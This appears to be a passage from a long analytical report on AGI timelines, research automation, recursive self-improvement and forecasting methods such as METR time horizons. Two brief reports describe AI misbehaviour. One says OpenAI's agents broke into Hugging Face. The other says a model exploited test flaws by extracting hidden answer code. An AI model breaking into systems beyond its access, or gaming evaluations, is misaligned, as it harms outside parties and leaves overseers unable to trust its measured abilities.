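Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, began with an even longer timeline. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* reports that SSI said it would release no products until it had developed superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. At that time it had about 20 employees, and investors valued it at $30 billion, six times its valuation the previous September. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said that it was focusing on research for now and that the answer would become clear.

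Patel also asked how SSI would recognize an idea as important as the transformer without the computers its rivals have. Sutskever answered that rivals reserve much of their computing for customers and much of their staff for sales and product features, so the gap in research resources is smaller than it looks. Patel pointed out that OpenAI, by public estimates, spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever thought that how a company uses the money mattered more, since large companies spread it over many projects. He also believes a company can show that a different approach works without the largest possible computers.

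Sutskever had already told Patel that SSI might change its plan to do without products if superintelligence took a long time, or because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. In July 2026, when SSI still had no product, Nvidia bought a stake that would let SSI increase its computing tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the company's total funding at $7 billion and reported that it might soon unveil a product, which investors had been pressing for. If the report is right, investors began to lose patience after about two years with a company founded expressly to avoid product cycles.

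Investors may need less patience than these companies' plans suggest. They can profit from a promising research result as soon as somebody will pay more for their shares, and that profit resembles the lump sum in the worked example. SSI's value rose sixfold before the company had anything to sell. Nvidia has another reason to invest, because research companies buy chips. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until the deal, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*.

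A company can also sell products while it looks for new methods. World Labs, founded by ImageNet creator Fei-Fei Li, works on world models too and has raised $1 billion. It started with a product for artists and architects and has since released another, Atlas, to developers, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Jensen Huang’s Nvidia legacy, Claude Fable 5.2 and Anthropic’s IPO*.

It is too early to judge any of these companies by whether they have made a breakthrough. If a laboratory's hazard rate for a breakthrough were 10% a year, it would have only an 18% chance of making one in its first two years, so failure in that time would be only weak evidence against its approach.

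### Whether researchers are converging on the same ideas

More companies should mean better odds of a discovery, unless they all try the same thing, as Sutskever thinks they do. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) looked for this convergence across computer science in 7.2 million papers from 1990 to 2025.

They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each paper's abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers used them. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword appears in the same number of papers and approaches 1 if a few keywords dominate. It changed little until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. In a field with only three keywords, the coefficient would be 0.27 if they appeared in 5, 8 and 17 papers, and 0.33 if they appeared in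 4, 7 and 19. The shift is noticeable, but the less popular topics don't disappear.

AI's share of computer science papers also grew over those eight years, from 40% to more than 55%. Citations became more concentrated, with their Gini coefficient rising from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

The team then followed authors who moved between AI, computer systems and theory, and found that 53.8% of 918,862 moves ended in AI. Up to half of all moves would end in AI even if equal numbers of people entered and left it. The figure implies a net flow into AI of at least about 8% of all moves. The AI category is also broad and includes work on QR codes and image encryption.

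The paper describes the typical newcomer to AI as a mid-career researcher and reports that the probability of moving peaks at age 31.8. But its methods section defines age as the number of years since a researcher's first publication. By that definition, the peak would fall among people in their fifties, which is hard to reconcile with "mid-career".

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust themselves rests on a separate analysis, which treats each noun in a title or abstract as an idea. It counts an idea once it appears in at least ten papers a year for two years running, and drops it after three years below that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The total number of ideas in the count levelled off and then fell below the ceiling of a fitted curve, with a slight fall after AlexNet and a sharper one after the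 transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a successful method uses up the variety of ideas that its successor would have to come from. They report a similar cycle in structural biology after two breakthroughs in that field.

The fitted curves are the weakest part of this evidence. Each has six adjustable numbers, including the year decline begins, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly observations. A curve that flexible can fit almost any six points, so the close fit does not confirm the theory. The latest decline may also be partly an artefact of incomplete data. The team downloaded the database in December 2025, before it could contain all of that year's papers, and an idea from 2024 counts only if it appears in enough papers from 2025. Lu and colleagues say that the period since 2022 is too short to draw a definite conclusion.

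Counting words is also an indirect way to count ideas. It would miss "chain of thought", a new idea named with old nouns, and would count a fashionable new name for an old method as an innovation. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the analysis with phrases, which partly answers this objection.

Even if attention has narrowed, Lu and colleagues don't establish that this delays discoveries. The three breakthroughs they name came five years apart, in 2012, 2017 and 2022. Large language models and reasoning models both arrived while attention was narrowing, and AlexNet transformed AI without making attention across computer science more concentrated. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that concentration may also be the efficient response to a method that works. They worry about what remains for the next cycle, and since nobody can tell which neglected idea will start it, they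 want institutions to keep supporting a wide range of ideas.

They also warn that requiring authors who submit more papers to review more, as several AI conferences now do to relieve overloaded reviewers, could make matters worse. The researchers simulated 100 scientists, five of whom submitted an average of 20 papers per round while the others submitted two. When reviewing duties rose steeply with submissions, those five would make up about a third of the reviewing pool, instead of a twentieth, before any matching by topic. Accepted papers then clustered around their tastes. However, the researchers gave a reviewer's taste 7.5 times as much weight as a paper's quality, which made such a result likely, and they present it only as an illustration.

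### Industry's share and the limits on publication

Corporate decisions affect the direction of the field more than they once did. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had grown from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also found that about 70% of new AI PhD graduates went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. When most researchers worked at universities, a salaried professor with a few students could keep working on a neglected idea, as some did with neural networks before 2012. A researcher in a company usually needs a manager's approval to do so.

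Companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold back strategically important work on generative AI for six months.

A company that can keep a method secret for longer earns more from it, so it has more reason to fund the research. But secrecy also slows discovery, because researchers elsewhere can't build on methods they haven't read about. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that later threatened Google's business. If Google had kept the design secret, it would have been better off commercially, but the field would probably have advanced more slowly.

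Secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether researchers are converging. Lu and colleagues can count only published papers, so their data leaves out Sutskever's ideas about generalization and any unusual projects that large companies keep confidential. Industry as a whole may therefore be exploring more than its papers show.

### The record of company laboratories

Companies have made discoveries despite their short planning cycles. Universities contributed earlier ideas such as attention, but the transformer, chain-of-thought prompting and o1 came from companies that were also competing to sell products.

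AlphaFold shows that a company can fund research for years even if it doesn't lead to a product. DeepMind started the project in 2016 and won an international contest in predicting protein structures in 2018. Two years later, a redesigned version reached an accuracy that many biologists considered a solution to the problem. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and its parent company, Alphabet, wrote off more than £1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. Alphabet could afford this because it earned tens of billions from advertising. A start-up with the same losses would have had to persuade its investors to keep funding it every year or two.

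Large companies also have the computers to test ideas that, like the transformer, show their full value only at large scale. The $5–6 billion that Patel cited for OpenAI's experiments would pay for at least 50 searches like the one in the worked example. OpenAI doesn't spend the money that way, since it runs many of its experiments to prepare the next model or product, but a small fraction of such a budget could still pay for several long searches.

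Hassabis has said that DeepMind divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation. If this is accurate, one of the largest AI laboratories is already preparing for the possibility that scaling will fall short. OpenAI has set dates for some of its research goals.

His figure is hard to interpret without a breakdown. A new training technique for the next Gemini and a ten-year search for continual learning could both count as innovation, but only the second requires planning years ahead. Most of the companies' famous discoveries improved something they were already building. The transformer began as a better way to translate text, which Google was already doing for millions of people, and reasoning training made OpenAI's existing models more useful. Both showed results early enough for managers to keep funding them. A method that performs worse than language models for its first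 five years would be harder to fund, even at a company that spends half its budget on new ideas.

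## Whether AI systems shorten the wait for discoveries

Past waiting times may be a poor guide if AI systems do the research. Backpropagation took 42 years to transform AI partly because few people worked on neural networks and their computers were slow. A company with thousands of capable AI researchers could try far more ideas in a year, and could afford long searches that nobody would fund at human salaries. Someone can dispute the timing claim on these grounds and still agree that a discovery is missing. Altman, for instance, thinks AI models are now smart enough to help find a successor to the transformer.

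In terms of the hazard rate, the objection is that AI raises the chance of a discovery in each year. How far it does so depends on how much of the search AI can speed up. Suppose a discovery has a hazard rate of 10% a year, and AI makes part of the work ten times faster while the rest takes as long as before:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Speed of the whole search | Chance of success within five years |
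|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 39% |
| 20% | 1.2 times | 46% |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 66% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 93% |

AI that writes code and runs experiments could greatly shorten the wait for a discovery if researchers spend most of their time on those tasks, but it would make little difference if they spend most of it working out what to try.

### OpenAI's dated goals

In October 2025 Altman set deadlines for automating OpenAI's own research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An AI assistant at the level of a research intern was due by September 2026, and a more capable researcher by March 2028. On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled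 person a few days. The 2028 researcher is also supposed to work under human supervision, but to be able to advance deep learning itself.

The announcement relies on OpenAI's own measurements, and the company's agents still needed a lot of help. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but these tasks are much shorter than the few days it mentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex.

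Use of coding agents at OpenAI has grown quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on them, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the research organization got 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more computing by then, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

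OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. Every type grew between January and August, especially technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the output. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by 2028 may itself depend on a discovery. If such a system needs continual learning, or better judgement than current training produces, someone first has to discover how to provide it, and the 2028 date is no more reliable than any other predicted date for a discovery. If it needs only better versions of today's agents, OpenAI can reasonably plan for it.

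### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic published a different measure, its R&D Automation Index, on 17 September 2026. The index grades the company's research tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

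None of it reached AL5, the level at which an AI system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and calls it a prototype.

The rise is remarkable, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure its share of the progress. Cheap agents may run many checks that people would otherwise have skipped, which could raise Claude's share without saving anyone time. A researcher could also hand over 90% of a project's tasks and keep the one decision that determines whether it succeeds.

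Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides an outside check on whether progress has sped up. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. If the pace had doubled at the start of March 2026, the best score would have been about 7 points above the trend line by early September. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored less than 2 points above it. A doubling that lasted all six months is unlikely, because it would have put the score just outside the trend line's margin of error. A smaller speed-up could easily fall within that margin, and some of the summer's research may not have reached a released model yet.

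### Running experiments and having ideas

Companies' figures mix routine work with original research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested original research alone in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional GPU time to write a paper on each question. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

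The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with ideas that the authors found reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but dropped them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, though it had about 110 hours left. It wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

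The agents consulted an AI reviewer, which never recommended accepting a draft and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that reliable AI reviews could serve as a reward for reinforcement learning, which might allow companies to train models in research judgement much as they train them in mathematics. But the researchers can't tell whether these reviews are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

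Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. A rerun of the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, which makes a fault in the original setup less likely. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. The result therefore applies only to the agents of mid-2026.

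Agents do much better when a program can score every attempt. According to the same paper, they have beaten human experts at optimizing models about as capable as GPT-2. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later, as reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

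Mathematics falls between these cases. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by finding an argument that people had missed, which is more than carrying out instructions. But people had already stated the conjecture and could check the answer. Language models also write convincing proofs that are wrong, so a claimed proof is only a candidate until specialists or proof-checking software have checked it. A successful software check confirms only that the proof establishes the statement entered into the program. People still have to judge whether that statement matches the original problem and whether it matters.

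Finding a missing principle of learning is harder than either test. Nobody has stated it as a problem with a definite answer, whereas Kirgis's agents received questions that people had already judged worth asking. AI could still shorten some delays like those in the past. For example, a system that had read every thesis might have connected backpropagation with neural networks years earlier.

### When progress speeds up further progress

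So far, this treats AI as a tool of fixed quality. But if AI improves AI research, the next system will be a better researcher, and progress might keep accelerating. Economists describe this with a model of how quickly technology improves:

growth rate of A = c × S^p × A^(−b)

A is the level of technology. In AI research it usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when the compute needed for a given result halves. S is research effort, including researchers, AI agents and the computing they use, and c is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent p measures how much extra effort helps. If p is 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, but p is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder. If b is 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 30% if effort stays the same.

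With a fixed number of human researchers and b above zero, progress slows. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a steady pace only because companies kept hiring more researchers.

The outcome can change once AI supplies the effort. In the simplest case S rises in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same computers do more research. Replacing S with A in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(p − b). Progress then accelerates if p/b is above 1, continues at a steady rate if it equals 1, and fades if it is below 1. If the first doubling of A takes a year, later doublings would take these times:

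| p | b | p/b | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |

In the top row, all the doublings together take less than eight years, however many there are, so the formula predicts infinite technology within that time. Something in the real world would obviously prevent this. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) emphasizes the time it takes to go round the loop once. Growth can head towards infinity in a finite time only if that time round the loop shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is hard to imagine while a company has to train each new model. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

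Ideas can become harder to find in a field even when p/b is well above 1. When growth is steady, rising effort exactly offsets rising difficulty, so p/b equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort. Chip density doubled about every two years, or 35% a year with continuous compounding, while the number of researchers grew by about 7% a year, so the ratio is about 5. If chips had done the research and effort had risen in proportion to their density, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling took more work than the last. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his colleagues' estimates imply a ratio of about a third.

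*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, assumes that AI's algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. This gives a ratio of ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the ratio would be 2.1, and if it had grown only 1.5-fold, the ratio would be 0.37. Published estimates of algorithmic progress span an even wider range, so we can't tell from AI's history whether the ratio is above or below 1.

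### Uneven help and limited computing

The simple model also assumes that AI helps with every part of the research. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55. Making it a hundred times as efficient cuts the total to 50.5, and no further improvement can bring it below 50. Cunningham's paper calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. It predicts that AI will help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take more. If progress requires a new architecture, the acceleration could end before anyone finds it.

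Research also uses a lot of computing. The same paper cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took most of the rest. Another estimate puts researchers' pay at around a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1% increase in human or AI labour should raise total research effort by about a third of 1%. Four times as much labour with no extra computing would then produce only about 1.6 times the effort. The gain would be smaller if agents and experiments can't easily replace each other, but the one attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

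Chip supply keeps growing, by about 3.3 times a year. Agents might also design cheaper experiments or abandon hopeless ones earlier. But some methods, such as the transformer, show much of their advantage only in large models, and reasoning cannot replace a large training run that nobody has tried. Limited computing would matter less for an idea that works in small tests, which is the kind Sutskever hopes to find. OpenAI already considers computing a limit and thinks it may matter more as agents remove other obstacles.

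Safety measures can restrict research too. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into the start-up Hugging Face, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Stricter rules for Astra followed in August, and over the next week the computing used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the whole industry will slow down. If it does, discoveries could take longer for reasons unrelated to their difficulty.

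### How strong the feedback is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more researchers or computing. Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index. If p/b equals 1, the acceleration sustains itself when those 6.5 points raise research productivity by the same factor, or about 15% per point. Based on reports of how much faster engineers work, the paper estimates that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents.

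By this calculation, the loop therefore has about 60% of the strength needed for an explosion. If that strength stays constant, and leaving aside growth in training compute, the same formula implies that efficiency would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as it would without the feedback. That could considerably shorten the wait for a discovery if the gain applied to the right kind of research.

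The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times in Cunningham's paper. He links his chart of the loop's strength to that paper's model, so they presumably disagree about its inputs. He still expects extremely fast progress by the standards of other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

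The most uncertain number is how much AI helps researchers. Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, while a METR survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates, with low confidence, that labour at Anthropic actually sped up only about 1.55 times. If the gain built up while Epoch's index rose 15 points, about a year's progress, a fourfold gain would mean 9% per point, close to the paper's estimate. A gain of 1.55 times would mean about 3% per point, and the loop would need to be about five times stronger, as in Naam's lower figure. All these figures come from staff reports or informed guesses, not from an experiment.

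Even with the optimistic productivity figure, therefore, the loop doesn't sustain itself. But the estimate describes the recent past, and the paper notes that the gain has been increasing. Two of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes another source of feedback, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In its simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of research in other fields. The simulation assumes this level of automation and doesn't predict when AI will reach it.

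The laboratories are more confident than the evidence allows, although not all of them claim an explosion. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall in the trend unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. Anthropic places itself in a scenario where efficiency keeps rising, people retain control of the direction, and human review of code has already become a bottleneck. OpenAI says that research as a whole will probably speed up less than its measures of coding and experiments suggest. Both companies benefit if investors expect their research to accelerate, and both choose which figures to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that the evidence available to outsiders depends almost entirely on such patchy, voluntary releases.

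A strong loop could also fail to produce the discovery in question. Cunningham's paper distinguishes the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and shows that the first could accelerate without the second. Agents might make training a thousand times cheaper and still leave a model unable to learn on the job. On present evidence, AI should shorten searches in which running experiments takes most of the time, so historical waits probably overestimate how long those searches will take. There is much less reason to discard historical waits as a guide when nobody knows what to try. Repeating Kirgis's test with each new generation of models would show whether AI is starting to help there too, especially if the agents also had to choose the question.

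## How to forecast when an unknown discovery may be needed

Forecasters who don't know whether AGI needs another discovery can extend a measured trend, start from the record of past failures, or work out several cases separately and average the results. These methods can give very different answers, mainly because each assumes something different about discoveries.

### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon is probably the trend that forecasters extend most often. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR defined it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

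P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here t is the human time, H is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is two hours and k is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. These percentages are averages over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. But on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

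The original paper estimated the horizon of the best model of early 2025 at about 50 minutes and found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, the leading models were too capable for the test to measure reliably, and METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR can estimate a horizon only if a model fails a fair number of tasks, and few of its tasks were that long. After METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January, the collection had 31 long tasks, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes a range with only 14 tasks, where one or two extra successes could raise the horizon considerably. Most of those tasks were security contests and machine learning jobs, which companies were already training their models to do.

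Cheating by models adds to the uncertainty. In June, METR (2026) found that its measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), using much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models can finish now doubles every 3.6 months.

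Going from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year takes 5.6 doublings, which would be about 20 months at the newest rate or 39 months at the original one. The starting point matters less than the rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, which would change the date by about four months at the newest rate.

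A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble the work that matters. Until the November update, METR mostly used self-contained problems with answers that a program could check. The update included some tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on them. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

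Companies' records of real work give much shorter horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend and Epoch's index were 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

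Part of the explanation may be the level of reliability he chose. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% between March and October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's type of curve through each month's pair of figures gives these rough values:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| k | 1.0 | 0.66 |
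| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changes. Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values are far below the task lengths that OpenAI reported, so the exact numbers are unreliable. On its own tasks, METR found that the two horizons followed similar trends. Still, the calculation shows how people could disagree about how much the same agents have improved. A researcher who can quickly check an agent's work and discard the failures would have seen rapid progress, while one who needs it to succeed almost every time would have seen very little.

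### What a trend assumes about discoveries

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It considers a curve that levels off a poor choice, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The exponential is a reasonable way to describe past results, but its fit to them cannot rule out a later slowdown.

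A forecaster can extend the line and still believe that AGI needs more discoveries, because the rise since 2019 already includes the effects of new methods, such as training on human feedback and training for reasoning. Extending the line without adjustment assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often as before and will help about as much. Adding several years for a missing discovery may therefore count the same delay twice.

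Seven years of data are too few to establish how often breakthroughs occur. Of the four that Jack Morris listed, two fall within the seven years that METR's trend covers. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap between them is about one to 29 years. The next gap could be much longer than the recent ones without contradicting the trend.

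The line also covers only the abilities that the tasks require. Models could solve longer and longer programming problems without learning to choose good research questions. The horizon would then keep rising even though AGI still required a discovery.

### A prior based on past failures

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson tried to forecast AGI while ignoring almost everything about how AI works. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and heard once a year how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

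He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Each year is a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and the forecaster begins by treating every value of that probability as equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of AGI was 1/66 in 2021 and about 20% by the end of 2036.

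Davidson rejected this result because the rule starts out absurdly optimistic. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure above 99%, though nothing about the research would have changed. His more general version is

E(p) = 1 / (N + n/v)

E(p) is the estimated chance of success in the next trial after n failures. The forecaster's estimate for the first trial is 1/N. The number v, which Davidson calls virtual successes, sets how strongly the forecaster holds on to that estimate. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) illustrates how an estimate that starts at 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a hundred failures if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

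To choose N, Davidson looked at how long people had taken to build other ambitious technologies, make inventions that transformed society and prove famous mathematical conjectures. He favoured an initial chance between 1/1,000 and 1/100 a year. With v = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Initial chance per year | AGI from 2021 to 2036 | AGI from 2027 to 2036, if none by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
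| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 4% | 3% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1% |

The initial estimate affects the forecast much more than the failures do. If the annual chance of AGI starts at 1/300, seventy years without AGI reduce it only to 1/370. Davidson concluded that the failures so far are not strong evidence against AGI by 2036. A forecaster who uses this method and gives AGI by 2036 less than about a 5% chance must have expected from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

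He also tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years, or in the compute used for the largest AI system, as a trial. Both had been growing fast, so these versions include many more trials by 2036 and give central estimates of 8% and 15%, respectively. He then averaged the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. He assumed that spending on the largest system's compute would reach $1 billion only by 2036. It will probably get there much sooner, so the compute version would now give a higher figure.

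The method does not account for how many discoveries are missing. Davidson tested a model in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. This model gave much lower chances of AGI in the early decades, but after a few decades its annual chance was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. By then, several steps might already be complete, and only one might remain under the model's assumptions.

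The prior's main weakness is that it leaves out evidence of how close AI is to the goal. In 2021, Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then so far from AGI. Since then, models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and now do much of the coding at AI companies, so the same omission probably makes the figures too low today. A 3% chance over the next decade is a sensible starting point only before taking those results into account.

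### A mixture of cases

A forecaster can also include the disagreement about missing discoveries in the calculation. Suppose that, in one case, AGI needs no further discovery and has a 50% chance of arriving within four years. If the hazard rate is constant, it is ln 2 / 4, or about 17% a year, which gives an 82% chance within ten years.

In the other case, AGI needs two discoveries, one after the other. The earlier two-discovery formula gives the chance of having both. An average wait of five years means a hazard rate of 20% a year, and a wait of fifteen years means about 6.7% a year.

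The forecaster gives the two cases even odds, much like Hassabis's "about 50-50" on whether any big ideas are missing. The combined forecast is then the average of the two:

| Average wait for each discovery | Years from now | No discovery needed | Two discoveries needed | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| 5 years | 10 | 82% | 59% | 71% |
| 15 years | 4 | 50% | 3% | 26% |
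| 15 years | 10 | 82% | 14% | 48% |

Tripling the wait lowers the four-year forecast by less than 10 percentage points but the ten-year forecast by more than 20. Two successive discoveries within four years are unlikely with either wait, so most of the four-year figure comes from the possibility that no discovery is needed. Ten years is enough time for both discoveries if they come quickly, but probably not if they come slowly.

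The wait matters even less over shorter periods. Two years ahead, the mixture gives 18% with five-year waits and 15% with fifteen-year waits. Forecasts for the next year or two therefore depend mostly on what people can do with existing methods. History is consistent with this, since even reasoning training took two years and eight months to go from the first paper on chain-of-thought prompting to a released model. But outsiders may not know about all the existing methods, as with OpenAI's early work on o1. Forecasts can also go wrong within a year, as they did when professional forecasters misjudged the MATH benchmark.

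The even odds are only a guess, so it is worth changing them:

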